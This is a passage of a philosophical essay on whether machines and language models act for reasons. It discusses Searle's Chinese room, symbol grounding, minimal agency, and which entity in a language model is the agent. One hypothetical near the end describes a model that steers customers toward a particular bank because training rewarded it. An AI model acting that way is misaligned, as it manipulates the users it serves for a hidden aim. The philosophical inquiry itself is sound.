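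The example is most troubling for Dennett. A machine with the table would be as predictable from the intentional stance as any person, so by his definition it would have beliefs. Dennett can reply that nothing that could exist in our universe would pass the test this way, and that a definition needn't cover machines that couldn't exist. The example is less of a problem for List, who treats behaviour as evidence, because finding the table would show that the evidence had been misleading. Rey and Butlin don't need a reply, since they never claimed that behaviour was enough. The table lacks the perceptions, inferences and values that they require, and the example supports them by showing that a machine's internal workings matter.

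Block's argument does not support Searle in the same way. Block holds that intelligence depends on how a system processes information, and he does not restrict it to creatures like us. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on different principles from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude for that reason that they aren't intelligent.

Block also has doubts about functionalism. Suppose a crew of tiny clerks operates the robot at the junction. One looks up the probability that the charger is on, another looks up the value of charging, a third multiplies the two numbers, and a fourth pulls a lever that turns the wheels. All the states that Butlin asks for are present and have their proper effects. Some functionalists say they would accept even this. If a good friend turned out to have clerks in his head, they would still think him intelligent,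 because an internal difference can't matter if it doesn't affect what he does or would do. Block's table undermines that defence because it shows that some such differences do matter.

It leaves open which ones. The Martians' unfamiliar psychology doesn't count against them, but the machine's use of the table does count against it. Rey can say that the clerks are like the Martians' psychology, an unusual way of producing the right organisation. Searle can say that they are like the table, because the only minds at work are the clerks', and no clerk wants the robot to reach the charger. Neither the junction test nor the intentional stance can decide between them, because the robot's behaviour and organisation are the same on both accounts.

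## The view that meaning depends on agency

Searle and Rey disagree about whether a robot's states mean anything, but both try to settle this before asking whether the robot acts for reasons. Some philosophers and scientists reverse the order. They think symbols get their meaning from how a creature interacts with the world, so we have to ask whether something is an agent before we can ask what its symbols mean to it.

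On this view, the man in the Chinese room never learns the word for hamburger because nothing he does there involves hamburgers. The view also raises a problem for the extended argument, which starts from a machine's lack of content and concludes that it has no reasons. If content comes from agency, we would have to know whether the machine is an agent before we could say that it lacked content, so we could not use its lack of content as evidence that it isn't an agent.

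### Giving the computer a body

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one, or have talked to people who have. The man in the Chinese room has only pieces of paper. Searle's critics at Yale therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could deal with hamburgers directly. Searle calls this the robot reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden, Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Stevan Harnad have endorsed some version of it.

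Searle answers in the 1980 paper that accepting the robot reply means conceding his point. The reply adds causal relations with the outside world to the program, which implies that thinking isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols. This concession does little to show that machines cannot act for reasons, since a machine can have a camera and wheels as well as a program.

Searle also denies that the additions help, because the man inside the robot receives the camera's output only as more symbols to work through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these symbols as binary digits on a ticker tape in the corner of the room, with extra rules for using them alongside the Chinese characters.

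Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link is wrong. Suppose a tiny clerk replaced part of a woman's optic nerve and passed on each pulse by hand, following a rule book. The clerk would see nothing, but we couldn't conclude that ordinary optic nerves don't help people see. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were, so his reply blocks Searle's conclusion without proving the opposite.

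In 1991 Fodor went further and argued that a system runs a program only if the symbols cause its steps directly, with nobody in between, so Searle in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Fodor didn't need this argument, because his earlier reply works even if Searle does run the program.

The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if Searle memorised the rules and then began to act among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. Searle probably would, but he would bring curiosity, an appetite and the knowledge that people use symbols to talk about things. We can't assume that a computer in a robot would have any of these.

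### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, objects that talk of connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" hides most of the difficulty. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters, so she never learns what any of them mean. If she already spoke another language, she might eventually decipher the Chinese, as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, because she would know the sorts of things people talk about. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn a first language this way. The symbol grounding problem is that a machine with only symbols is in the same position as someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary.

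Harnad's solution starts with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a system needs something like a copy of the shapes they cast on its retina or camera. To recognise both as horses, it must filter such copies down to the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn this filtering. The word "horse" then names whatever passes the filter, and other words can build on it. A system that recognised horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad is more hopeful than Searle and criticises only AI that works purely with symbols, whereas Searle objects to neural networks too.

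Language models have revived the grounding problem because they learn so much from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain "deeply divided" about whether these models understand what they read and write. Harnad holds, in *Language Writ Large* (2024), that ChatGPT lacks the direct connection through senses and movement that ties words to things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. A model finds patterns in sentences about Paris written by people with some connection to the city, and it learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France.

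But many people who know this fact have never been to France and have only read or heard about it, so second-hand knowledge can't be the whole problem. Unlike a model trained only on text, these people have dealt with at least some things first-hand. *A Categorical Analysis* adds a social requirement. When someone claims that snow is white, others can ask her to justify the claim and hold her to it, and this side of meaning "requires genuine agency".

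### The paradox of intentions

A machine that sorts tomatoes on a conveyor belt might have the sort of filter Harnad describes and print "ripe" whenever a ripe tomato goes past. But ripeness, a certain shade of red and a certain pattern of light all help cause the machine to print the word, and it isn't obvious what makes the word stand for one of them and not the others.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that causal connections never settle this by themselves. When a chemist says "gold", her word has connections with the metal, but also with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. A man who points at a cat is also pointing at an animal, a colour and perhaps a flea. According to Müller, what singles out the metal is partly that the chemist wants to refer to it. But wanting is itself about something, which produces a circle:

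1. A system's symbols can come to mean something to it only if it already wants or intends something.
2. Wanting or intending something requires states that already have meaning.
3. So a system that starts without meaning can never acquire any.

Müller uses this paradox against the theory that the mind is a computer. If the mind computes with meaningful symbols, it must have had some meaning from the start. If it computes with meaningless ones, it starts without desires and so never acquires meaning. Either way, the theory has to treat meaning as innate.

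Müller thinks that the Chinese room makes a computer seem more like a person than it is. The man in the room understands the rules, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it, while a computer doesn't want to. Searle tries to show that the man cannot learn Chinese by shuffling symbols, but Müller needs to claim only that a computer will not learn it, even if it could. He suspects that desire is what separates people and other animals from computers, and that it isn't computational.

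Meaning and agency can't depend on each other quite this strictly, because then humans could have neither. Every person grew from a single cell, and life began with matter that didn't mean anything. If human meaning is innate, we still have to explain how our ancestors came to have it. Unless there has always been meaning in the universe, some creature must have acquired meaning and agency without starting with either, and a machine might be able to do the same.

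### Ways out of the circle

Designers can build meaning into a machine, as programmers did for Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could interpret sentences, make plans and carry them out. But as Nunes and Antunes (2024) point out in *Machines of Meaning*, the meaning came from the programmers, who had worked out what each of Shakey's symbols stood for.

Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo tried to rule out such borrowing by requiring that meaning be neither innate nor supplied from outside. They proposed a simple wall-following device whose symbols get their first meanings from the internal states that accompany its actions. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects that Floridi and Taddeo also deny the device any goals. Without goals it can't succeed or fail, so it means no more by its actions than a sunflower does by turning towards the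 sun, and they agree that the sunflower means nothing. But if they gave the device goals, they would break their own requirement. Müller makes a similar complaint about the roboticist Luc Steels, who announced in 2008 that AI had solved the grounding problem with robots that learn to communicate. Müller asks for whom the communication is a success, since the programmers decided what would count as one.

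The same paper suggests a better way out of the circle. Müller remarks that plants and single-celled organisms have goals, and so can do better or worse, although they have no semantics. If he is right, the second step of the circle is false, because something can have a goal before any of its states has meaning. Müller doesn't use this to answer his earlier paradox, but we can test whether such simple goals could take the place of the chemist's desire.

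When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the activity of its receptors has many causes, including the sugar, the fruit that leaked it and the wasp that pierced the fruit. Of these, the bacterium feeds only on the sugar, so its needs single out the sugar without any intention to refer to it. Its needs also make mistakes possible. If a chemist added a substance that set off the receptors but provided no nourishment, swimming towards it would be a mistake, whatever anyone thought about it.

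Nunes and Antunes mention vervet monkeys, whose young can make a fixed set of calls from birth but don't know when to use them. The young make mistakes at first and improve by watching adults. A monkey that learns which call warns of an eagle falls somewhere between a bacterium that has goals and a chemist who can use the word "gold". So meaning may develop gradually out of needs that existed before it.

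A machine could ground meaning in the same way if it had goals of its own. Nunes and Antunes allow these goals to be either acquired or designed. They say a robot will never be hungry as a person is, but it could still ground the word "hungry" if its goal were to feed hungry people. Others think a goal designed into a robot belongs to the designer.

### Why a language model might not be an agent

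Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take the stricter view. They use a definition of minimal agency that Barandiaran developed earlier with other colleagues, whose three conditions they call individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. A bacterium meets all three. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of, including those in the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Because it has to keep making them, sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It swims toward sugar and away from poison, and it produces this movement itself. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed may also benefit from the movement, but she doesn't produce it.

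The process that sustains an agent does not have to be metabolic. Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can also sustain itself. For example, someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper, and by doing so she remains a philosopher.

They argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third. People and equipment outside the system keep it in existence, and its own activity does nothing to sustain it. It is also unclear whether the supposed agent is the network, the text that passes through it or the hardware underneath. Its training reduces an error that the developers defined, so the norms are the developers' and not its own. Its answers look purposeful because it learned from texts that people wrote for purposes. It does nothing until somebody sends a prompt.

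Barandiaran and Almendros concede some ground on this last point, since a model with a memory, tools and a way of checking its plans comes closer to being the source of its actions. They compare a bare language model to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. This comparison helps the other side, because he plainly acts for reasons even though he keeps them on paper.

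None of these objections is about syntax. Barandiaran and Almendros even accept that language models can comfortably count as agents if thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations. If someone refuted Searle by proving that the room as a whole understands Chinese, the room would still not be an agent by their standard, because it would depend on other people for its upkeep and a wrong answer would have no consequences for it. But their standard is more permissive than Searle's argument in one way. A machine that sustained itself and acted on the resulting norms would be an agent even if a program produced everything it did.

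### Computers and caring

John Haugeland, who introduced the distinction between original and derivative intentionality, also rejects both the Chinese room argument and the idea that computers are like us. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he calls Searle's point about the man in the room "quite beside the point", because nobody suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. Yet he is confident that computers can't take responsibility for what they do, and he thinks original intentionality depends on this ability.

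Haugeland argues that a thought is about something only if it can be right or wrong, depending on how that thing is. In science, an experiment may conflict with a theory, but the conflict makes no difference unless somebody minds. A person who didn't "give a damn" whether the two agreed couldn't be a scientist, and a scientist must sometimes be ready to give up the whole theory. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, reports his view that "computers don't give a damn". On this view, they also can't understand some of what people say, because a listener who had never felt guilt, shame or embarrassment would miss the point.

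Caring seems closer to acting for a reason than self-maintenance does. The cold gave the woman a reason to light a fire because she minded being cold. But Haugeland describes a kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only human beings have. It can require giving up a theory, which a dog that wants its dinner never has to do. If the dog acts for a reason, a less demanding kind of caring must be enough.

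Haugeland argues that computers fall short because people can choose whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He dismisses as absurd the idea that someone who refuses out of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule. However, he is comparing a whole person with a processor. A neuron can't refuse to fire when its neighbours stimulate it enough, but the person it belongs to can refuse an order. Likewise, a chip can't decline an instruction, but a language model running on it often declines a request. Neither the model's refusal nor the chip's inability to refuse shows whether the model cares about anything.

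### Must an agent keep itself going?

Developers use a measure of error to train a language model, but the measure plays no part after training. If the model has acquired goals by then, it pursues them without the measure, and they can be its own even though they came from training. Barandiaran and Almendros would reply that nothing counts as failure for the model itself. Part of their evidence is that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. This evidence is out of date. Models that write out their reasoning often notice and correct errors partway through, and coding agents test their own work and rewrite the parts that fail. These systems apply a standard without being prompted, though they may still have nothing to lose by failing to meet it.

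According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Ziemke argued in 2016 that layers of bodily regulation might give a robot a basis for emotion and meaning. A robot that monitors its charge, slows down when its joints overheat and replaces its own worn parts could have something to lose. If Searle climbed inside it, the symbol for "low battery" would be just another squiggle to him. But if he handled it wrongly, the robot would stop, whatever anyone took the squiggle to mean. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) describes the problem as producing meaning within an artificial agent that isn't parasitic on human interpretation. The robot's needs look like a good place to start on that problem, because they exist whether or not anyone recognises them.

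According to Müller, Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that existing robots still lack a precarious life. A robot with a flat battery can wait unchanged until somebody charges it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether something has reasons. If doctors learned to freeze people and revive them unharmed, hungry people would still go to the kitchen because they wanted food.

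People also act for reasons that have little to do with keeping themselves going. A hunger striker refuses food to change a law. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that she is preserving her identity as a campaigner at the expense of her body. But a man who gives up smoking is trying to break a self-sustaining habit and stop being a smoker. They could answer that he is preserving some deeper identity, such as that of a responsible father. If we are allowed to look for an identity behind every action, though, we could also say that a coding agent that keeps working until its tests pass is preserving its identity as a programmer.

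Self-maintenance doesn't seem to be enough for acting for a reason either. The bacterium meets all three conditions, but few people would say it swims in the light of a consideration. Self-maintenance does give a clear account of what makes a goal a system's own. The bacterium's goals are its own because it would cease to exist if it stopped meeting them, which isn't true of an email filter or a smart toaster. People can also make a goal their own by adopting a cause that does nothing to keep them alive. Anyone who thinks a machine can have its own goals without maintaining itself needs to explain what in the machine would correspond to adopting a goal.

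## Who acts when a program runs: the operator, the system or a simulated agent

To ask whether a machine's goals are its own, we first need to say what "the machine" refers to. Roger Schank credited a computer with understanding stories in the title of a 1978 paper, but in the body he credited his program, SAM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the success of the Chinese room argument depends on what is supposed to do the understanding. Searle finds no understanding in the man who runs the program. If the program produces a separate understander or agent, the man's lack of understanding doesn't show that this other agent lacks it too.

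### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system that answers the questions, along with the ledger of rules, the stock of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper for his intermediate results. Defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but think the whole system does. Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions. Margaret Boden adds that people, rather than their brains, see bean sprouts, so we shouldn't expect to find a robot's understanding in the part that serves as its brain.

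In the 1980 paper, Searle says he is somewhat embarrassed even to answer the claim that the whole system understands Chinese. He finds it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone does not. In reply, he imagines memorising the rules and symbols, doing all the calculations in his head, and working outdoors. In that case, he would still understand no Chinese. Since every part of the system would be in him, he concludes that the system wouldn't understand Chinese either.

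It doesn't quite follow that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch one could not solve them. So something inside a person can do what the person can't. Searle considers a version of this reply, on which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answers that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the man knows about the squiggles because he reads the rules. Searle has described the Chinese subsystem's knowledge from the man's point of view, which the reply tells us not to take.

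Searle also complains that the systems reply begs the question. He sees no reason to believe in a second subsystem that understands except that it runs a program and gives the right answers, and he doesn't think that is enough. By that standard, he says, his stomach might have a mind, since we can describe digestion as information processing. He is right that good answers aren't enough, as Block's table of conversations shows. But Rey relies on how a system reaches its answers, and nothing in a stomach draws inferences or weighs goals.

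### One operator, two speakers

The virtual mind reply holds that a running program may create a new agent that is neither the operator nor the system as a whole. A character in a video game, for example, can be brave, stupid or fluent in Chinese without the console being any of these. The reply avoids attributing beliefs to a man plus a pile of paper, which may seem odd even to people who like the systems reply. Marvin Minsky suggested a version of the virtual mind reply when Searle's argument first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

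The philosopher David Cole has developed this reply in most detail. He notes that Searle tells us very little about the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, how tall the speaker is and what he had for breakfast. If the program can pass for a Chinese speaker, it will answer, but the answers won't be about Searle. His memories and opinions don't affect them, and the only trait of his that matters is his willingness to work hard.

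Cole then imagines that the same program also answers questions in Korean. The Chinese answers might suggest a retired teacher who admires Mao, and the Korean answers a young fisherman who has no interest in politics. Each denies knowing the other's language. Cole argues as follows:

1. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker are not the same, since they differ in what they know and believe.
2. Searle is the Chinese speaker only if he is also the Korean speaker, because he is related to both in the same way.
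3. He can't be both, or they would be the same after all.
4. So he is neither.

The same reasoning applies to a computer that runs the program, but this reasoning doesn't prove that any such speakers exist. Cole concludes that *if* running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the operator is not the one who understands. Tim Maudlin similarly says only that Searle has not ruled out separate minds existing at the same time.

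In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, his 1990 comments on Cole, Rapaport argues that Cole is wrong to focus on identity. On his view, Searle isn't identical to either speaker but implements both, as one computer can run two programs. Rapaport also distinguishes a program, which is a text that does nothing by itself, from a process, which is a program in execution together with a record of the next instruction and the values of its variables. If no information passes between the Chinese and Korean parts, there are two processes, even if someone has written them as one program.

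This improves on Cole's account, but it leads Rapaport to the surprising conclusion that Searle understands Chinese without realising it. Rapaport thinks that whatever a process does, the machine running it does too. He compares Searle to a student who follows rules for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers without having been told what the rules are for. If she is given 12 and 18 and writes down 6, she has computed their greatest common divisor, even if she would deny it.

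The physicist Roger Penrose finds the idea of a virtual mind incredible. He imagines a room as big as India, whose inhabitants do the processing, and thinks it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding that none of them was aware of. Cole had already imagined the reverse case, in which each of his own neurons was conscious and knew about the chemicals it released to its neighbours. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they understood English, and they would be wrong. Penrose may still be right about India, but we can't tell from how it would seem to the inhabitants.

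### Playing chess without knowing it

Both replies concern understanding, but we can adapt the thought experiment to be about action. Much of what we need comes from Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of instructions in ordinary language that a person could follow without knowing the game. Suppose that an operator who has never heard of chess sits alone in a room, follows the instructions, writes "N-KB3" on a slip of paper, and pushes it under the door. The people outside recognise this as a knight's move, make it on their board, and send back a move of their own.

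Like Searle in the original room, the operator acts for reasons unrelated to what the symbols mean. He writes them because the rules call for them and his employers pay him to follow the rules. So he intentionally writes "N-KB3" without intentionally moving a knight.

Rapaport would presumably say that the operator plays chess without knowing it, as the student finds divisors without knowing it. We can grant this, because finding a divisor only requires getting from the numbers to the right result. Attributing the reasons for a move to the operator is harder. The program may have selected the knight's move because it protects a bishop, but that can't be the operator's reason for writing the symbols, since he doesn't know there is a bishop.

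If anyone moves the knight in order to protect the bishop, it must be the system or a virtual player. Turing wrote the program, but he may never have thought about this position, and he could lose a game to his own instructions. Searle can reject both remaining candidates by saying that the game is observer-relative, since marks on a slip of paper are chess moves only because people treat them as chess moves. On this view, the only player is the person outside.

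Searle can't say this if the symbols control a robot. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits in the room following his notebooks, unaware of the destruction. The buildings have collapsed however anyone interprets the symbols. According to the Encyclopedia, Searle isn't guilty of homicide because he is not the agent who commits these acts.

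This is nearly right. Davidson's man did alert the prowler when he turned on the light, though not intentionally. By the same reasoning, Searle may have wrecked Tokyo by writing the symbols that control the robot, but he didn't wreck it intentionally or for a reason. Suppose the robot crushes power stations but steps around hospitals, and takes another street when tanks block its way. Nothing Searle believes or wants explains this pattern. He would have written the symbols just as willingly if they had made the robot plant trees, so if anyone chose the power stations, it was someone else.

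Perhaps nobody acted when the robot destroyed some buildings and spared others, just as nobody acts when a typhoon does the same. Or the programmers might have drawn up a list of targets, in which case the robot is their weapon. The system and the virtual agent are serious candidates only if the program itself works out what to attack, in ways that nobody laid down in advance. The story doesn't include this detail. Searle didn't need to describe a program because he intended his argument to cover all of them, but anyone who wants to find a second agent has to examine how the program works.

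Cole's argument about the two languages applies to action too. A single program could control two robots, one trying to knock down a tower and the other trying to protect it. Opposing moves don't always require two agents, since a woman playing chess against herself moves for both sides. But she knows what both sides are doing, and she has a purpose, such as practising an opening, that explains the moves of each. Searle's wages explain why he writes symbols, but not why he writes those particular symbols.

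The robot also makes the operator's slowness harder to ignore. A man working with pencil and paper might need years to calculate a single step, and the robot would fall over long before he finished. Dennett thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings won't survive in them. Maudlin replies that a very slow system could still think. That may be true of thinking, but to dodge the shell the robot has to move before it arrives. The example therefore requires an operator enormously faster than any human being, and it is hard to be sure what such a person would notice about what he was doing.

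### When the operator's own arm moves

In the Tokyo example, we can at least point to the robot. Searle's answer to the systems reply removes the robot, because he does everything in the system himself. Suppose he has memorised rules for when to raise his arm in response to the sounds he hears. He doesn't know what the sounds mean or what raising his arm will do. He is at an auction in Shanghai, the sounds are an auctioneer calling out prices in Chinese, and each time he raises his arm he bids for a vase. When the price passes 9,000 yuan, he follows the rules and keeps his arm down.

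Searle intentionally raises his arm, but he doesn't intentionally bid. If someone else is bidding, it is hard to say who. The only body is Searle's, and the rules and symbols exist only in his memory. He can also stop whenever he likes, so every bid depends on his decision to keep following the rules. This is Searle's best case, because we normally tell agents apart by their bodies, and once Searle has raised his arm, there seems to be nothing left for a second agent to do.

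Anyone who claims there is a second agent must hold that one movement can be two actions, which different agents perform for different reasons. They must also explain how the second agent's reason can cause the arm to move when Searle's decision comes between the reason and the movement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, in which one of Otto's neurons fails and surgeons install an artificial one beside it, which Searle controls by radio. When the neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light comes on in Searle's room, and he works some switches as his program directs. The artificial neuron then does whatever the old one would have done. If Otto goes to the auction and raises his arm to bid, he is the one bidding, and for his own reasons, although Searle could have refused to work the switches. So an action can be Otto's even if it depends on someone else's decision.

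But Otto has the rest of his brain, and nobody doubts that he exists. The supposed second bidder at the auction has only what Searle remembers. To make a case for this bidder, the defender must find something among the remembered symbols that functions as a desire for the vase and a belief that it is worth a certain amount. The bidding must also depend on it. Suppose a hypnotist changed one number in Searle's memory from 9,000 to 5,000. Searle would stop raising his arm sooner and wouldn't know why. If the hypnotist instead gave him a passion for Chinese vases, the bidding would go on as before. Cole and Ned Block compare the memorised version to multiple personality, and this kind of evidence would support the comparison.

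Searle would answer that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, because he runs it by following rules in English. But he also runs Otto's artificial neuron by following rules in English, and that doesn't make Otto part of Searle.

The limit of 9,000 needn't belong to a second bidder, however. A man who bids for a friend may also remember a limit, and then the friend is the one who wants the vase. If the programmers chose the limit, Searle is bidding for them, and we needn't suppose that anyone else is in his head. The defender needs a program that works out the limit itself, perhaps by comparing this vase with others it has come across and considering what else the money could buy. Even then, Searle can deny that the remembered symbols are about vases, but he would be relying on his view that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, and no longer on having memorised everything.

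### What the operator's ignorance proves

Searle doesn't understand Chinese in the original room, and he doesn't intend to bid at the auction. Most people will accept both claims. To conclude that nothing understands Chinese, or that nobody intends to bid, we need the further premise that nothing else has what the operator lacks.

Searle supports this premise by saying that a computer has nothing he doesn't have, since he has the same program and carries out the same steps. But things with the same ingredients can differ in what they do, and a whole often has abilities that its parts lack. As Paul and Patricia Churchland put it, no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

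The further premise may be more plausible for understanding than for action. When somebody understands a sentence, we expect someone to be aware of understanding it, and the operator is the only person in the room we could ask. We are more used to the idea that a group can do something none of its members does. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. No single student translated it, but it would be natural to say that they translated it together.

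Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. That seems compatible with saying that the students translated the sentence, as long as we don't add that the stadium meant to. Groups that clearly act for reasons usually include people who know those reasons. A clerk may stamp a form without knowing that the company is suing a rival, but the directors know. If a room-driven robot attacks power stations and neither the operator nor the programmers had this in mind, no one involved knows why. The comparison with groups therefore makes a second agent easier to believe in, but gives us little reason to think there is one.

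The operator's ignorance is not a reason to think that the system understands. We don't infer that a barrel organ knows what tune it is playing just because the man turning its handle doesn't.

### The network, the process or the character

With language models, the choice between these candidates now arises for real systems. The network is a very large set of numbers. A company runs copies of it on many computers, so one conversation may move between machines. The same network may also give legal advice to one user while playing a pirate for another.

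Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) lists Chalmers's four candidates for the quasi-agent in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*: the model itself, the hardware that serves it, a virtual instance of the model, and a virtual "thread". A thread is roughly the sequence of pieces of hardware that carry on one conversation. Chalmers concludes that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to settle whether a quasi-belief is a real belief, the question Searle would want to begin with.

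Something can be real without being on any one machine. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares the quasi-agent to an online shopping cart. Different computers around the world may run the cart at different times, but a customer who adds a kettle today can expect to find it there tomorrow.

We have good reasons to identify the agent with the thread rather than the network or the hardware. The network is like Rapaport's program, which does nothing until something runs it. One user can also ask the network to sell a car for as much as possible while another asks the same network to buy one for as little as possible. If the agent were the hardware, strangers whose conversations shared a machine would be talking to the same agent, and any of them might get a new agent halfway through if their conversation moved to another machine. The thread preserves what has happened so far, which an agent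 needs to carry out a plan.

But Cole's argument also raises a problem for the view that the thread is the agent. Suppose a user asks a model to write both sides of a negotiation. The buyer and the seller appear in the same thread and want opposite things, so the thread can't be identical to both of them. Perhaps each character is a separate agent, or perhaps the thread is like a novelist, who can write both parts without wanting what either character wants.

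Characters are also less definite than people. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes conversational systems that can take on endlessly varied personas, and finds that trying to make sense of such a being ends in something like the Buddhist idea of emptiness. Shanahan (2024), who admits to using the word "agent" liberally, finds role play especially hard to interpret when a system plays many characters at once. For example, a model playing a retired sailor might say that he was born in Hull, but if we regenerated the same reply, it might say Bergen. Before the reply, there may have been no fact about which sailor the user was talking to. If the two sailors would also do different things, it is hard to say that either existed, with an intention, before the reply.

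Rapaport's remarks about actors suggest that characters sometimes really do things. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't kill anyone when he "kills" Polonius, but if he kisses Ophelia, he really kisses the actress. Similarly, a model that plays a ruthless trader in a story sells nothing, but if we connect it to a brokerage account, it sells real shares even though it is still playing a character.

When an actor plays Hamlet, we know that the real reasons are the actor's. He kisses the actress because the play calls for it, whatever Hamlet feels. It is much less clear that anyone is playing the trader, since the chips don't even have a reason to follow the rules, as Searle does in the room.

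We can look for the agent by changing one candidate at a time and observing how the behaviour changes. Suppose that a network playing a trader sells shares in a panic, but keeps them when we ask it to play a cautious pensioner. If anything wanted a quick sale, it was the character. Now suppose that the network steers customers towards the same bank whether it plays the trader, the pensioner or a pirate, because training rewarded it for doing so. It would then make more sense to attribute this aim to the network, or to the process that runs it, than to three characters who happen to agree. A single system could show both patterns, so there may be no single answer to which entity is the agent.

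The difference between a character's aim and a network's aim has practical consequences, even if Congdon is right that the search for what we are physically talking to reaches a dead end. Rewriting the instructions might be enough to stop the panic selling, but a company that wanted to stop the model from favouring the bank would probably have to retrain it.

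## Whether the content of a machine's states explains what it does

Whether the agent is the network, the thread or a character, it acts for a reason only if what it represents helps to explain what it does. When a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining, it matters that her belief is about rain. If it had been about the price of fish, she would have left the umbrella at home. Some philosophers suspect that the content of a computer's states could not matter in this way. The physical form of its symbols already determines every step, so what they mean seems to make no difference.

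### The idle-content problem

A vending machine drops a can when someone inserts a coin of the right size and weight. The coin's value has no effect on the machine, and a worthless disc of the same size and weight would work just as well. Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The pitch and loudness of the notes break the glass, and it would have broken even if the words had meant something else, or nothing.

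Symbols in a computer seem to be in the same position, because a circuit responds to a voltage whatever that voltage stands for. This difficulty is different from Searle's, which is that the symbols mean nothing to the machine. Even if he were wrong about that, their meaning might still play no part in causing what the machine does.

The same difficulty arises for brains. A neuron fires when the chemicals that reach it change its voltage enough, whatever the signals are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a precursor to Searle's argument in which Gottfried Leibniz imagines a thinking machine large enough to walk into, like a mill. Inside, we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. The Encyclopedia adds that if we walked around inside an enlarged brain, we would see squirts of neurotransmitters at best. We would not see a belief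 about rain causing anything there either.

Davidson's claim that reasons are causes doesn't remove the difficulty. A belief might cause an action through its physical properties alone, just as a song can break a glass through its pitch, whatever its words mean. Saying that people's beliefs have intrinsic content doesn't help either, because that content could still play no part in causing the action.

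So either content doesn't explain behaviour even in people, and nobody takes an umbrella because of what she believes, or content can explain the behaviour of a system whose parts respond only to physical form. Hardly anyone will accept the first option. If the second is true, the fact that a machine's circuits don't respond to meaning isn't enough to show that content can't explain what the machine does.

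### Recipes and cakes

One might still object that computers are worse off than brains because a program is only a set of formal rules. In 2010 Searle wrote that we can specify a program without mentioning any physical system that runs it, and that such a specification leaves out the brain's power to cause thought. Chalmers's parody about recipes targets this kind of argument. A running program has physical effects that the written program lacks, just as someone who follows a recipe puts real butter and flour into a real oven.

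The parody doesn't prove that meaning is one of those effects. The recipe works because butter and flour have the right chemistry, and Searle can say that silicon lacks what meaning requires. The parody also doesn't solve the idle-content problem, which arose because the physical causes inside a computer made content look idle.

### Dretske's solution

The vending machine example suggests how content could still explain what a machine does. The coin's value doesn't make the can drop, but it helps explain why the machine drops cans for objects of that size and weight, because the manufacturers built it that way knowing that such coins are worth a pound. A fact that plays no part in setting off a process can therefore explain why the process works as it does.

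In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske uses this distinction to show how meaning could matter. Suppose a young bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and is sick. From then on it leaves monarchs alone. On Dretske's account, this happens in four steps:

1. A state in the bird's brain indicates monarchs. It normally occurs only when there is a monarch in front of the bird, much as smoke normally occurs only when there is a fire.
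2. Learning connects this state to a movement. After the bird has been sick, the state makes it turn away.
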